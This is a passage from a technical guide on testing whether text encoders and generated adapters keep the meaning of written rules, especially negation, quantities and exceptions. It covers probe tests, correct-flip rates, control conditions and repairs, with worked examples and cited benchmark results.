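The paper acknowledges that Baral had no harmless paraphrases to compare these with. A margin of 0.04 would be quite good if replacing a word with a synonym changed the score by only 0.01, but useless if it changed the score by 0.10.

Tests should include separate pairs for numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether 13 encoders could match questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with an answer giving a 20 percent stake rather than a 5 percent one. The encoders were right 54 percent of the time on average, where chance is 50. This task is harder than distinguishing 30 days from 300, because the encoder has to reflect which number is larger. But the researchers also found that ordinary surrounding text made the embeddings of sentences with neighboring numbers nearly identical.

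Each harmful edit needs a harmless one of about the same size. These examples can serve as the close-wording half of a test:

| Edit | Anchor | Changed meaning | Same meaning | Overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation | Agents must refuse refunds after 30 days | Agents may refuse refunds after 30 days | Agents shall refuse refunds after 30 days | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Quantity | Refuse refund requests made after 30 days | Refuse refund requests made after 300 days | Refuse refund requests made after thirty days | 0.75, 0.75 |
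| Roles | On weekends the manager can overrule the agent | On weekends the agent can overrule the manager | The manager can overrule the agent on weekends | 1.00, 1.00 |
| "And" or "or" | Refuse items that are late and opened | Refuse items that are late or opened | Refuse items that are late and unsealed | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Lost exception | Refuse late refunds unless the item is faulty | Refuse late refunds | Refuse late refunds except faulty items | 0.38, 0.40 |

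About half the anchors should permit something and half should forbid something, so that the opposite version isn't always the one with the negative word. The changed rules also have to be as plausible as the originals, as SugarCrepe showed for captions. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) includes typos and random replacement words alongside synonyms, antonyms and negations, and these two are useful reference points. If a typo moves the embedding as far as "may" does, a user can learn very little from the shift for "may".

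Software can generate most of the pairs, but someone still has to check them. Michail and colleagues used a natural language inference (NLI) model to reject altered texts that still seemed to follow from the original. They then inspected 200 pairs from each of three datasets by hand and judged 99 to 100 percent of them valid.

The test texts should also be as long as the real specifications. In the same study, accuracy fell by about 15 percent from single sentences to paragraphs, even though the edit still changed only one sentence. A one-line refund rule is a good first test, but if the encoder will receive a two-page policy, the tests should also include the same edits within that policy.

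### Scoring three anchors by hand

Suppose an encoder gives these cosines between each anchor and its four variants. The numbers are made up, and the first row is the refund rule.

| Anchor | Close, same | Close, opposite | Distant, same | Distant, opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The AUROC for close wording is calculated by comparing each of the three same-meaning scores with each of the three opposite-meaning scores, for nine comparisons in total. A higher same-meaning score counts as a win, and a tie counts as half a win. The 0.97 is higher than all three opposite-meaning scores, 0.95 is higher than 0.90 and 0.94, and 0.93 is higher than only 0.90. That makes six wins, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67.

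For distant wording, the paraphrase score of 0.80 is higher than all three reversal scores, and 0.74 and 0.71 are each higher than one, so the AUROC is 5/9, or 0.56. The obvious test compares distant paraphrases with close reversals. The highest paraphrase score is then 0.80 and the lowest reversal score is 0.90, so the AUROC is 0/9. Comparing close paraphrases with distant reversals gives 9/9. The same encoder can therefore get an AUROC of 0 or 1 on the same three rules, depending on which variants the tester writes.

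Another useful measure is the number of anchors that have a higher cosine with their close paraphrase than with their close reversal. All three anchors do, but the AUROC is only 0.67 because some rules have higher cosines overall. A gate applies one threshold to every rule, so it needs a good AUROC across anchors. A hypernetwork has no such threshold, so the within-anchor count is a better first indication that the embedding responds to the reversal.

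Three anchors are far too few for a real test. If m same-meaning and n opposite-meaning scores carry no information, their AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)]

With ten of each, the standard deviation is 0.13, so chance alone gives a value from about 0.24 to 0.76 in 19 tests out of 20. With 50 of each, the range narrows to 0.39–0.61. The formula assumes independent scores, so it is only a rough guide when many variants come from a few anchors. The width of these ranges explains why most of Frias's results for a single encoder at a single overlap level can't be distinguished from chance.

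### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark for a gate should limit both how many harmful edits the gate approves and how many faithful rewrites it blocks, because a gate that blocks everything would meet a limit on approvals alone. Both should be measured at the exact threshold the gate will use.

A stricter pass mark requires a larger test. If a gate makes no mistakes on n independent harmful edits, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its true error rate is about 3/n. Showing that the error rate is at most 5 percent therefore takes about 60 edits without a mistake, and showing that it is at most 1 percent takes about 300. A gate on study-drug instructions probably needs the larger test for each kind of edit.

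An average across kinds of edit can hide complete failure on one of them. Lin (2025), in *Perceptual Reality Transformer*, tested encoders on 672 synthetic comparisons involving negation, certainty, duration, motion and other distinctions. When the wrong option was a minimal edit, MiniLM got every negation comparison right and every duration, motion and location comparison wrong. The wrong option repeated most of the query's wording, so these failures partly reflect the encoder's tendency to favor shared wording, but the same was true of the negation comparisons. A test should therefore require an encoder to pass each kind of edit separately.

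The score on the second author's set matters most. Frias had decided in advance that the combined rule must reach 0.70 there, and it scored 0.533, so it clearly failed. Without that threshold, it would have been tempting to cite the 0.750 on the first set instead.

### Checking what cosine misses

Failing the cosine test is conclusive for a gate, which uses only the cosine. An encoder that feeds a hypernetwork could fail the test and still be usable, because the embedding may contain the distinction with too little weight to affect the cosine.

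Lin gives a small example. Let the unit vector u stand for a rule's topic and wording, and add one coordinate that is ε for "refuse" and −ε for "approve". The anchor is (u, ε), its paraphrase is (u′, ε) and its reversal is (u, −ε). If ρ is the cosine between u and u′, then

cos(anchor, paraphrase) = (ρ + ε²)/(1 + ε²)

cos(anchor, reversal) = (1 − ε²)/(1 + ε²)

and the reversal is closer whenever 2ε² < 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the paraphrase scores 0.81 and the reversal 0.92. Yet the sign of the last coordinate gives the right decision every time.

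A linear probe can find such a coordinate. The tester keeps the encoder fixed, labels each embedding "refuse" or "approve", trains a simple classifier on some of the anchors, and tests it on all the variants of the remaining anchors. Lin trained probes on one wording and tested them on paraphrases about new content. Average accuracy was 93.5 percent for MPNet, 83.9 for MiniLM and 64.0 for CLIP's text encoder, where chance is 50. As before, the average alone doesn't show a failure, since CLIP's probe got only 37.5 percent right on motion.

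A probe can also separate "refuse" from "approve" by detecting only the verb. Adding "do not refuse" and "do not approve" makes the test harder, because the right decision then depends on both the verb and the "not". A classifier that adds up one weight per word can get at most three of these four forms right. If a probe gets all four right on new anchors, that is good evidence that the encoder has combined the verb and the "not". Role swaps also work well, because both versions have the same words and such a classifier can't tell them apart.

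*Excess Separability* (2026) generalizes this check by training the best possible classifier on surface features alone and measuring how much the probe adds. It also recommends a control with random labels, an idea from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For specifications, this means giving each anchor a random label, training the probe on some of the anchor's wordings and testing it on the others. A probe that does well on this control has memorized the anchors. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were less prone to this than small neural networks with similar accuracy, at least for identifying parts of speech. Even so, a linear probe on 768 coordinates can fit almost any labeling of a few hundred texts, so its accuracy on the training anchors is not evidence that the encoder represents the property being tested.

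Probe accuracy also needs the right baseline. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) subtracts the score that always guessing the most common label would get from the probe's score. Probes on one recent encoder beat this baseline by 62.9 points for topic, 35.6 for emotion and 10.7 for stance on climate change, but only 0.3 for offensiveness. Cosine similarity barely reflected any of the four. Stance is the closest of these to the decision in a written rule, and its modest score is a reason to test whether an encoder's embeddings contain that decision rather than assume they do.

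If an encoder passes the probe test but fails the cosine test, it may still suit a hypernetwork, but not a gate. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, for example, CLIP scored images without an object above images with it only 11.2 percent of the time when the query was "no X". Strengthening the part of the text embedding not explained by the object's name raised this to about 66 percent. The same change didn't help with "neither A nor B", because that part of the embedding pointed in the wrong direction.

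If both fail, the distinction may still be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) treats linear probes as lower bounds for this reason. The next step is a small nonlinear probe with the same controls and held-out anchors. If that also fails on a few hundred varied anchors, a different encoder is more likely to help than a larger hypernetwork.

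## Testing whether the specification reaches the model's behavior

A probe can show that an embedding distinguishes a rule from its reversal, but whether this affects behavior depends on later networks, which can amplify a weak distinction or leave a strong one unused. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that several robot policies encode their command but use it only when the scene leaves the goal unclear. On one set of simulated object-handling tasks, the policy OFT succeeded in 100 percent of trials with its command and 96 percent without it. Removing the command lowered π0.5's success rate from 91.0 to 31.6 percent and SmolVLA's from 89.2 percent to zero.

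*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) reports the same problem in multimodal language models, where probes could still extract non-text information at the final layer although the model failed to use it in its output. The only reliable test of a specification is therefore to run the whole system and count how often its behavior changes as the text requires.

### The procedure

The test changes the specification and keeps everything else the same:

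1. Take a minimal pair of specifications, s and s′, such as "Do not give refunds after 30 days" and "Give refunds after 30 days". Add a paraphrase of each, with wording matched as in the encoder test.
2. Choose inputs for which the two rules require different behavior, such as a refund request for a kettle bought 45 days ago. Add some for which they require the same behavior, such as a question about opening hours.
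3. Generate the control signals c = h(g(s)) and c′ = h(g(s′)), and one for each paraphrase.
4. Run the larger model on every input with each control signal, using the same settings. Repeat some runs without changing anything.
5. Label each answer "refunds", "refuses" or "unclear" without knowing which control signal produced it.

The test can't show whether a model follows the specification if the inputs alone reveal what to do. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot policy trained without any instructions succeeded on 44.6 percent of simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for one trained with them, because the task was usually clear from the scene. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring at least two feasible actions in every scene, only one of which matches the instruction. Likewise, the refund test needs requests that a shop could reasonably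 grant or refuse.

Some tests should also require behavior that goes against the model's habits. According to *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), robot policies that receive an unfamiliar instruction often repeat a well-practiced action with a familiar object. Similarly, a customer-service model that usually refuses late refunds will appear to follow the rules if the test contains only rules that forbid late refunds.

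### Three measures

The correct-flip rate is the share of pairs for which the model behaves correctly under both specifications. For n pairs with inputs xᵢ and required behaviors yᵢ and yᵢ′, it is

F = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[M(xᵢ; cᵢ) = yᵢ and M(xᵢ; cᵢ′) = yᵢ′]

where 1[…] is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. As in the NevIR test, a model that ignores the difference scores 0 and random choice scores 25 percent. Ordinary accuracy would be 50 percent for both.

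*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar measure for image moderation, where the same photograph may be acceptable under one policy and not under another. GuardReasoner-VL-3B handled only about 3 percent of the policy changes correctly. Its F1 score was 59.2 out of 100, while always answering "unsafe" would get about 67 on a set that is half unsafe. Gemini 3 Flash handled 51 percent of the changes correctly, and a 7-billion-parameter model that Song and colleagues trained on matched policies handled 72 percent.

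The second measure is stability under paraphrase, the share of inputs for which the behavior stays the same when only the wording changes. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) recommends reporting results for these "nuisance" changes separately from results for "counterfactual" changes, which call for a different action. Stability alone can be misleading. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that robot policies tolerated reworded commands mainly because they ignored the language. When the researchers changed the target from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell nearly to zero, and the robots tended to go for the original object.

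Some changes in behavior occur even when the text stays the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, therefore compute an excess flip rate:

excess = (flips after rewording) − (flips between identical runs)

One study tested language models that judge whether an AI agent broke a written policy. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7 to 9 percent of its verdicts after certain rewordings, and on that figure alone it would have looked the least stable of the four main models. But it also changed 6.8 percent of its verdicts when the same prompt was rerun, so most of the apparent sensitivity was noise.

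The third measure is compliance with each clause of a compound rule. Take the rule "Log every refund request. Refuse refunds after 30 days unless the item is faulty." A refund request for a working kettle bought 45 days ago tests the time limit, a request for a faulty one tests the exception, and both test the logging. The tester should report a rate for each clause and the share of inputs on which the model follows every clause that applies. If the model follows each of three clauses 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it follows all three about 73 percent of the time.

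Removing a clause should also change the decisions that depend on it and no others. Deleting the exception should change the decision for the faulty kettle but not for the working one. A model that always refunds faulty items would comply with the exception perfectly but fail this check, because it would still refund the faulty kettle after the deletion.

### Controls

A good flip rate could still have the wrong cause, and a poor one could have several. Six controls help separate them:

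| Control | What the result means |
|---|---|
| A specification for another task | If it works as well as the right one, the test doesn't require the specification, or the generator produces much the same control signal for every text. |
| The specification's words in random order | If the correct flips continue, the system needs only the words and not their order. |
| The specification with its negation deleted | If behavior stays the same, the "not" has no effect. |
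| A random control signal of equal size | If it changes behavior as often, the changes may come from disturbing the model. |
| No control signal | This shows which behavior the larger model already prefers. |
| The same text in the larger model's prompt | If the model fails here too, it may be unable to apply the rule even with the full text. |

The first control can be decisive. For example, Li and Chen's search agent did as well with the wrong skill document as with the right one.

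Shuffling the words leaves "not" in the text, so a system that only detects that word can still flip its behavior correctly. Correct flips should disappear for a role swap, because shuffling removes the only difference between the two versions. A more extreme test replaces the text with nonsense. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot given "xxx" as its instruction still picked up the salad dressing and moved almost exactly as it had with the real command.

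Deleting the negation is the main test for a pair that differs only by "not", and a separate control for a pair that differs in something else, such as an exception. A related control replaces the main word with a blank. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators on prompts that mention an object the image should not show. The five open models it tested drew the object for 34 to 64 percent of simple negated prompts. To measure how often the object would have appeared without being named, the study replaced its name with a blank and generated the images again.

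Random control signals can themselves change a model's behavior. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) studied prompts with two conflicting skills, where the model followed one and ignored the other. Adding a random vector to Qwen3-4B's activations switched it to the other skill in 11.4 percent of cases (confidence interval 3.3 to 21.4 percent), and only 46 percent of outputs kept following the original skill alone. A weaker random vector at a later layer caused a switch in 2.9 percent of cases. The random signal should therefore be the same size as the real one at each layer, and the tester should try several random vectors.

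The prompt control is a useful reference, but an encoder path can beat it, especially if the encoder path's training included similar rules. *vSFT* gave an agent the same written feedback either in its prompt or as a generated adapter, and the agent often failed to follow the feedback in its prompt.

### Guard models that read their policy

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a similar test on guard models, which receive a written policy in their prompt and decide whether a conversation violates it. They took conversations that violated a policy and removed only the violated rule from the policy, so the correct verdict changed from "unsafe" to "safe". In a separate test, they kept every rule but reordered them, which should not have affected the verdict.

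| Guard model | Correct switch to "safe" after rule removal, % | Same verdict after reordering, % | Accuracy, original order, % | Accuracy, changed order, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 79.6 | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82 | 89.1 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36 | 86.7 | 81.7 | 74.2 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | | 65.7 | 60.7 | 67.1 |

DynaGuard-8B specializes in written policies and was the most accurate of the four with the original order. It was also the worst at detecting that the violated rule had been removed, and it lost over 7 points of accuracy when the order changed. Good accuracy on a fixed policy is therefore weak evidence that a guard applies the rules it receives. Li and colleagues conclude that specialized training weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. They may be right, but they did not test the 8-billion-parameter model it was trained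 from.

The removal scores are also ambiguous. The models' accuracy and F1 scores on this benchmark imply that Qwen3-4B flagged fewer than a third of the violations when it had the full policy, so it can't have switched from "unsafe" to "safe" on 64 percent of them. Either the rate covers only the violations it had flagged, or it also counts conversations it had wrongly called safe from the start.

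Qwen3-4B's bias towards "safe" also shows up in a harder version of the benchmark by Li and colleagues, where some unsafe conversations became safe because the violated rule was removed. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 56.9 to 63.1 percent, while that of DynaGuard-4B, a smaller relative of DynaGuard-8B, fell from 71.8 to 59.5 percent. The correct-flip rate avoids this ambiguity because it counts only cases where the model was also right before the rule was removed. Removing an unrelated rule would be a good control, since the verdict should then remain "unsafe".

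Weng and colleagues' judges responded much more consistently to real policy changes. When the policy changed from strict to lenient, the four main judges changed 32 to 71 percent of their verdicts, almost always to "safe". Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy, without changing their content, raised the share of changed verdicts 2.7 to 9.1 percentage points above the rate seen when rerunning the same policy. For a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, the move did not raise the share above that rate.

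Every judge responded at least three times as often to the real change as to any cosmetic one, so the paper's numbers don't support its conclusion that judges react to both with comparable strength. Cosmetic changes are still a problem, because some of them altered verdicts in clear-cut cases. Both studies tested models that receive the policy as text, so an encoder can't cause every failure to follow a policy.

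### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose a tester writes 200 pairs of customer-service rules and chooses one input for each pair. The tester runs the larger model first with adapters generated from the embedded rules (the encoder path), then with the same rules in its prompt (the prompt path). The counts here are made up.

| Result for a pair | Encoder path | Prompt path |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under both rules | 104 | 172 |
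| Same behavior under both rules | 84 | 22 |
| Opposite of what each rule requires | 4 | 2 |
| At least one unclear answer | 8 | 4 |

The correct-flip rate is 52 percent for the encoder path and 86 percent for the prompt path. In most of the encoder path's failures, behavior does not change between the two specifications in a pair, which suggests that reversing the specification's meaning has little effect. If behavior had often changed in the wrong direction, that would suggest a different fault, such as a control signal that points the wrong way.

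For a rate p measured on n independent pairs, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

1.96 √[p(1 − p)/n]

With 200 pairs and a rate near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the encoder path's true rate is probably between 45 and 59 percent. At a rate of 86 percent, the margin is about 5 points.

Because both paths use the same pairs, the tester can compare them pair by pair. Suppose that, of 200 pairs, 74 flip correctly only on the prompt path and 6 only on the encoder path. The difference is (74 − 6)/200, or 34 percentage points, with a margin of about 7. Reporting both counts is useful because a small net difference can hide many changes in both directions. In *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), reasoning corrected about 23 percent of the verdicts that a guard model reasoned about and turned about 17 percent from right to wrong.

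Two hundred pairs are enough to estimate an overall rate but not a detailed breakdown. If only 40 test negation, the margin of error for negation is about 15 points. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many pairs. Smaller effects, such as instability under paraphrase, also need more data. Weng and colleagues calculated that 200 items gave them an 80 percent chance of detecting an excess flip rate of 7 points, and that 300 gave them more than an 85 percent chance of detecting 5 points.

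Running more inputs on the same few rules helps less than it seems, because results for the same rule tend to be correlated. If each rule has m inputs and their results have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the number of runs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 pairs, ten inputs each and ρ = 0.5, the 200 results are equivalent to about 36 independent ones, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points instead of 7.

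### Finding where the distinction disappears

The good result on the prompt path shows that the larger model can apply most of these rules. The loss must therefore occur in the encoder, in the hypernetwork or in the way the adapter affects the model. To find out which, the tester can train a probe at each stage and count the held-out pairs for which it identifies both rules correctly. Suppose the results are:

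| Stage | Pairs with both rules right, of 200 |
|---|---|
| Embedding, read by a probe | 184 |
| Control signal, read by a probe | 112 |
| Behavior with the generated adapter | 104 |

The largest drop is between the embedding and the control signal, so the hypernetwork is the likely cause, and replacing the encoder would probably help little. If the probe had found the right rules for only 112 pairs in the embedding, the encoder would have been the first thing to check. If it had found them for 184 pairs in the control signal, the problem would probably have been how the adapter acts on the larger model.

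Comparing distances takes less work. At each stage, the tester divides the distance between a rule and its reversal by the distance between the rule and its paraphrase. If this ratio is 0.9 for the embeddings and 0.2 for the control signals, the hypernetwork has reduced the effect of reversing the rule far more than the effect of rewording it.

Both checks require a way to compare adapters. Two adapters can contain different numbers and have the same effect, since (BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible matrix R, so it is better to compare the changes BAx that they make to the model's activations on a fixed set of inputs. This also avoids training a probe on the raw adapter, which may be far too large for a few hundred examples, since even Li and Chen's compact control signals contain 2.36 million numbers each.

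*Prompt Reinjection* (2026) ran a similar test inside image generators, training identical small classifiers at every layer to identify each prompt token's category. Accuracy fell steadily with depth in SD3, SD3.5 and FLUX, and fell most for words about spatial relations. This suggests that the generators gradually lose information about those words, though a network may also discard a word's category after using it. A probe result is therefore more convincing when the model's behavior fails in the same cases.

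A decoder can replace a probe for testing the embedding. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) uses a decoder that takes an embedding and a question and writes an answer. For the refund rule, the question could be whether a customer may get a refund after 45 days. Asking this tests the decision more directly than using a classifier that only predicts whether the text contains "not".

Two further experiments test the last stage. The first trains a separate adapter for each rule, directly on examples of correct behavior. If the model's behavior then flips correctly between the rules, an adapter of that size can express the distinction and the error comes from the generator. The second strengthens the difference between the two generated signals, c and c′, by using c + k(c − c′) for several values of k. If the behavior starts to flip correctly, the difference was in the right direction but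 too weak.

The tester should try several strengths of the control signal, because the model's behavior may change abruptly as the strength increases. Li and Chen's signal had little effect on how the agent searched at a quarter or half of its trained strength. It worked at full strength, and the model broke down at one and a half times that strength.

Robot tasks can be scored in stages. Zhao and colleagues give half the score for reaching the right object and half for lifting it. A robot that reaches for the wrong cup has probably misunderstood the command, while one that reaches the right cup and drops it has a control problem. Treating both as the same failure would make the text encoder look worse than it is.

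### From results to next steps

| Result pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt path works, but a probe can't find the distinction in the embedding | The encoder lost it or stores it in a form the probe can't extract | Try a nonlinear probe, then another encoder |
| A probe finds the distinction in the embedding but not in the control signal | The hypernetwork didn't learn to use it | Check whether its training data included such pairs |
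| The control signals differ clearly, but behavior doesn't change | The signal is too weak or acts in the wrong place | Vary its strength and layer, and compare it with a directly trained adapter |
| Both the encoder path and the prompt path fail | The larger model can't apply the rule, or the inputs don't test it | Try a simpler rule and have people check the inputs |
| Behavior is stable under paraphrase, but few pairs flip | The system largely ignores the specification | Run a specification for another task and no control signal |
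| Many pairs flip, but paraphrases also change behavior | The system responds to wording, or its outputs are noisy | Measure the flip rate between identical runs |
| Shuffled negation rules still flip correctly | The system detects the word "not" without using its position | Test role swaps and rules with two clauses, only one of them negated |
| A random signal changes behavior as often as the real one | The signal disturbs the model | Lower its strength and count unclear answers separately |
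| One clause fails in the full rule but works alone | The embedding or control signal loses clauses when it combines them | Add the other clauses one at a time |

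## Repairs and what each one costs

A developer whose system ignores a "not" can retrain the encoder, adjust its vectors, change how people write the rules, or give the larger model the text. Most published gains from these repairs come from search and image matching, so the developer still has to check that the system's behavior improves. The check should use rules from a new author, because a gate repair that worked on Frias's first set of texts scored close to chance on the second.

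### Training the encoder on negation

Truong and colleagues retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 on edited sentences. GPT-3.5 negated each sentence in four ways: adding "not" to the verb, using a word such as "no" or "nobody", adding a prefix or suffix, and replacing the main verb with an opposite. It also wrote two hedged versions, such as "I will probably go to school" for "I will go to school". The researchers discarded versions that differed from the original by more than 60 characters, which left about 31,000 sentences and 248,000 training examples.

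Training uses the usual contrastive loss, with the hedged versions as matches and the negated versions as hard negatives. Both are small edits, so the encoder can't lower the loss by rejecting every altered sentence, as NegCLIP could.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR, pairs ranked correctly, % | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR, queries ranked correctly, % | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| General tests: classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
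| General tests: sentence similarity | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| General tests: clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| General tests: retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Average over 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

The retrained encoder does about as well on NevIR as GritLM-7B, a far larger model. An encoder trained on 80,000 pairs with only simple verb negation reached 18.1 percent, so the variety of the examples seems to matter. The general average dropped only slightly, but retrieval and clustering each lost about a sixth of their score. A specification encoder doesn't have to be good at search, but it does have to represent what a rule is about, and the clustering loss suggests the retrained encoder may do this less well.

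Adding hedged sentences made the retrieval loss smaller. On a smaller set of general tests, the retrieval score fell from 48.5 to 30.9 after training with negated sentences alone, and to 34.6 after training with both negated and hedged sentences.

The hedged examples are also a hazard for written policies. The list of hedging words includes "may", "should" and "can", so this training pulls "Agents may refuse late refunds" towards "Agents refuse late refunds". Frias's production guard already handled weakened obligations worse than any other type of edit. Anyone who reuses this method for policies should treat such pairs as mismatches and use true paraphrases as the matches.

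### Steering CLIP towards negation

Developers who can't retrain an encoder can re-weight its coordinates, as Cao did, or move its vectors. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, looked for a direction in CLIP's text encoder that represents negation. They had a language model negate 4,000 photo captions, then trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell the originals from the negated versions. The layer 4 classifier labeled at least 99 percent of new captions correctly.

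The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction w. When a query contains a negation, the software replaces the end-of-text vector h at every layer with

(1 − α)h + α|h|w

where α sets the strength. The best value was 0.13, and larger ones distorted the rest of the meaning.

The researchers tested this by searching 25,000 photographs with 900 short queries, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". A vision-language model judged the results. The top photograph was right for 44.9 percent of queries with ordinary CLIP, 54.3 percent with steering, and 53.1 percent with the CLIP model that Alhamoud and colleagues had fine-tuned on millions of negated captions. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than steering when either of two smaller models was the judge, so the paper's claim that steering beats every alternative is too strong. But steering did about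 as well with far less data.

A classifier can reach 99 percent accuracy by detecting words such as "no", so the direction w may indicate only that something is negated. "Refuse late refunds but do not log them" and "Log late refunds but do not refuse them" would both be shifted along w, and the shift would not show which duty the "not" cancels.

Sammani and colleagues also criticize the usual scoring of negated image search. NegBench counts only one photograph as correct for each caption, although a caption such as "a kitchen with no person" fits many photographs. The score also combines finding the right scene with leaving out the forbidden object, so they use a judge to assess each separately. The last column here is the second figure divided by the first.

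| Model | Right scene, % | Right scene without the forbidden object, % | Share of right scenes without it, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.2 | 40.3 | 85 |
| ConCLIP | 47.2 | 41.6 | 88 |
| NegCLIP | 62.0 | 53.1 | 86 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on negated captions | 49.9 | 43.8 | 88 |

NegCLIP scores much higher than CLIP on negated search, but nearly all of its advantage comes from finding the right scene. Choosing an encoder by its negated-search score could therefore bring almost no improvement in handling "not".

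Fine-tuning may not carry over to unusual scenes either. In a test of ten queries such as "a giraffe but not outdoors", ordinary CLIP returned a correct top image for six, two fine-tuned versions for five each, and steering for eight. Ten queries are too few to rank the methods.

### Scoring the excluded part separately

Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, avoid encoding the negation at all. A language model splits "a street with no cars" into "a street" and "cars", and CLIP encodes each phrase separately. Call the two vectors a and n, and the angle between them θ. The method looks for images whose cosine with a is at least t and whose cosine with n is below t. It scores every image by its cosine with the middle of that region:

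d = [ sin(α + θ/2)·a − sin(α − θ/2)·n ] / sin θ, where α = arccos t

The paper's equation has a plus sign before the second term, but the algorithm has the minus sign that the geometry requires.

Suppose a and n have a cosine of 0.8, so θ is 36.9° and sin θ is 0.6. With t = 0.9, α is 25.8° and

d = (0.698a − 0.129n)/0.6 = 1.16a − 0.21n

The cosines in this table are made up.

| Photograph | Cosine with "a street" | Cosine with "cars" | Score |
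|---|---|---|---|
| Street with cars | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.268 |
| Empty street | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.271 |

The busy street matches "a street" better, perhaps because most photographed streets have cars, but subtracting some of "cars" puts the empty street first. The correction is small, so if the busy street's cosine with "a street" were 0.30, its score would be 0.291 and it would still rank first.

Values of the threshold t from 0.90 to 0.95 worked best in the paper's tests, but at 0.95 the second term in this example changes sign, so the formula adds a little of "cars" instead of subtracting it. This happens whenever the cosine between the two phrases is below 2t² − 1, and an implementation should set the second term to zero in those cases.

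On NegBench's multiple-choice questions about VOC2007 photographs, the method raised CLIP's accuracy from 37.9 to 81.1 percent. When the correct caption was negative, accuracy rose from 3.0 to 84.2 percent. Queries without a negation keep their original scores. The paper calls the method training-free, which is true of CLIP but not of the whole system. The researchers fine-tuned the language model that splits the captions on small parts of COCO and VOC2007, and they tuned t for each dataset. The method now depends on the splitter to handle the "not" correctly. If the splitter puts "cars" in the wrong part, the formula can't correct the mistake.

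The closest test to a control system used GALIP, an image generator that takes a CLIP text embedding as input. Correcting the embedding raised the share of images that showed the wanted content and left out the forbidden content from 27.3 to 59.7 percent. A network can therefore use the corrected embedding, although about 40 percent of the images were still wrong.

Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues also argue that no single vector can represent "not a cat", but they overlook negative scores in their proof, and their own method ends with a single vector, d.

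*Negation Matters* (Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar) penalizes images that resemble the excluded phrase. At its strongest setting, the penalty is 0.45 times the image's cosine with "cars". In the harder version of the example, it lowers the busy street's score from 0.291 to 0.170 and the empty street's from 0.271 to 0.181, so the empty street ranks first again. The paper's full score also uses two more directions, one of which points away from "a street with cars".

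The new method ranked the right video first in 28.9 percent of negated video searches, compared with 26.1 percent for the earlier method. For photographs, the two methods were nearly equal, at 30.2 and 29.9 percent. The paper gives both 27.7 and 29.1 percent as the photograph score for what appears to be the same version without the penalty, so the penalty may add anywhere from 1.1 to 2.5 points. Each query needs two calls to a 14-billion-parameter language model.

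### Rewriting the rule

A developer can also have a language model or a person rewrite each prohibition as an affirmative instruction, so that the "not" never reaches the encoder. "Do not give refunds after 30 days" could become "After 30 days, explain that the return period has ended." Truong and colleagues report that Rezaei and Blanco had GPT-3.5 rewrite negated benchmark texts this way in 2024 because models handle affirmative text better.

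The form of a negation can matter even when its meaning doesn't change. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that language models' accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as the word "not". For an encoder, though, changing "do not give" to "refuse" probably isn't enough to fix the error.

Rewriting is cheap because it happens once per rule instead of once per message, and a person can check the results. The check is necessary because fluent rewrites can change a rule:

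| Original | Rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Do not give refunds after 30 days | Give refunds within 30 days | A limit on late refunds became a duty to pay early ones |
| Pick up a drink that is not red | Pick up the green drink | The robot can no longer pick up a blue one |
| Do not discuss other customers' orders | Discuss only this customer's order | The model can no longer give the opening hours |
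| Do not share addresses without consent | Keep all addresses private | Consent no longer makes a difference |

Even replacing one negative word with another can change the meaning. When Yoon and colleagues built their negated questions, a language model checked whether each one negated the whole of the original question. Of the questions that failed this check, 84 percent used "never", and they failed mostly because "never" adds a meaning about time.

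Rewriting is hardest for commands about a changing scene, as the second row of the table shows. "Not red" has no fixed affirmative equivalent, so the rewriter has to see which drinks are present. NegaAlign learned such equivalents inside a robot policy, but only for the commands it was trained on.

### Separate fields and negative prompts

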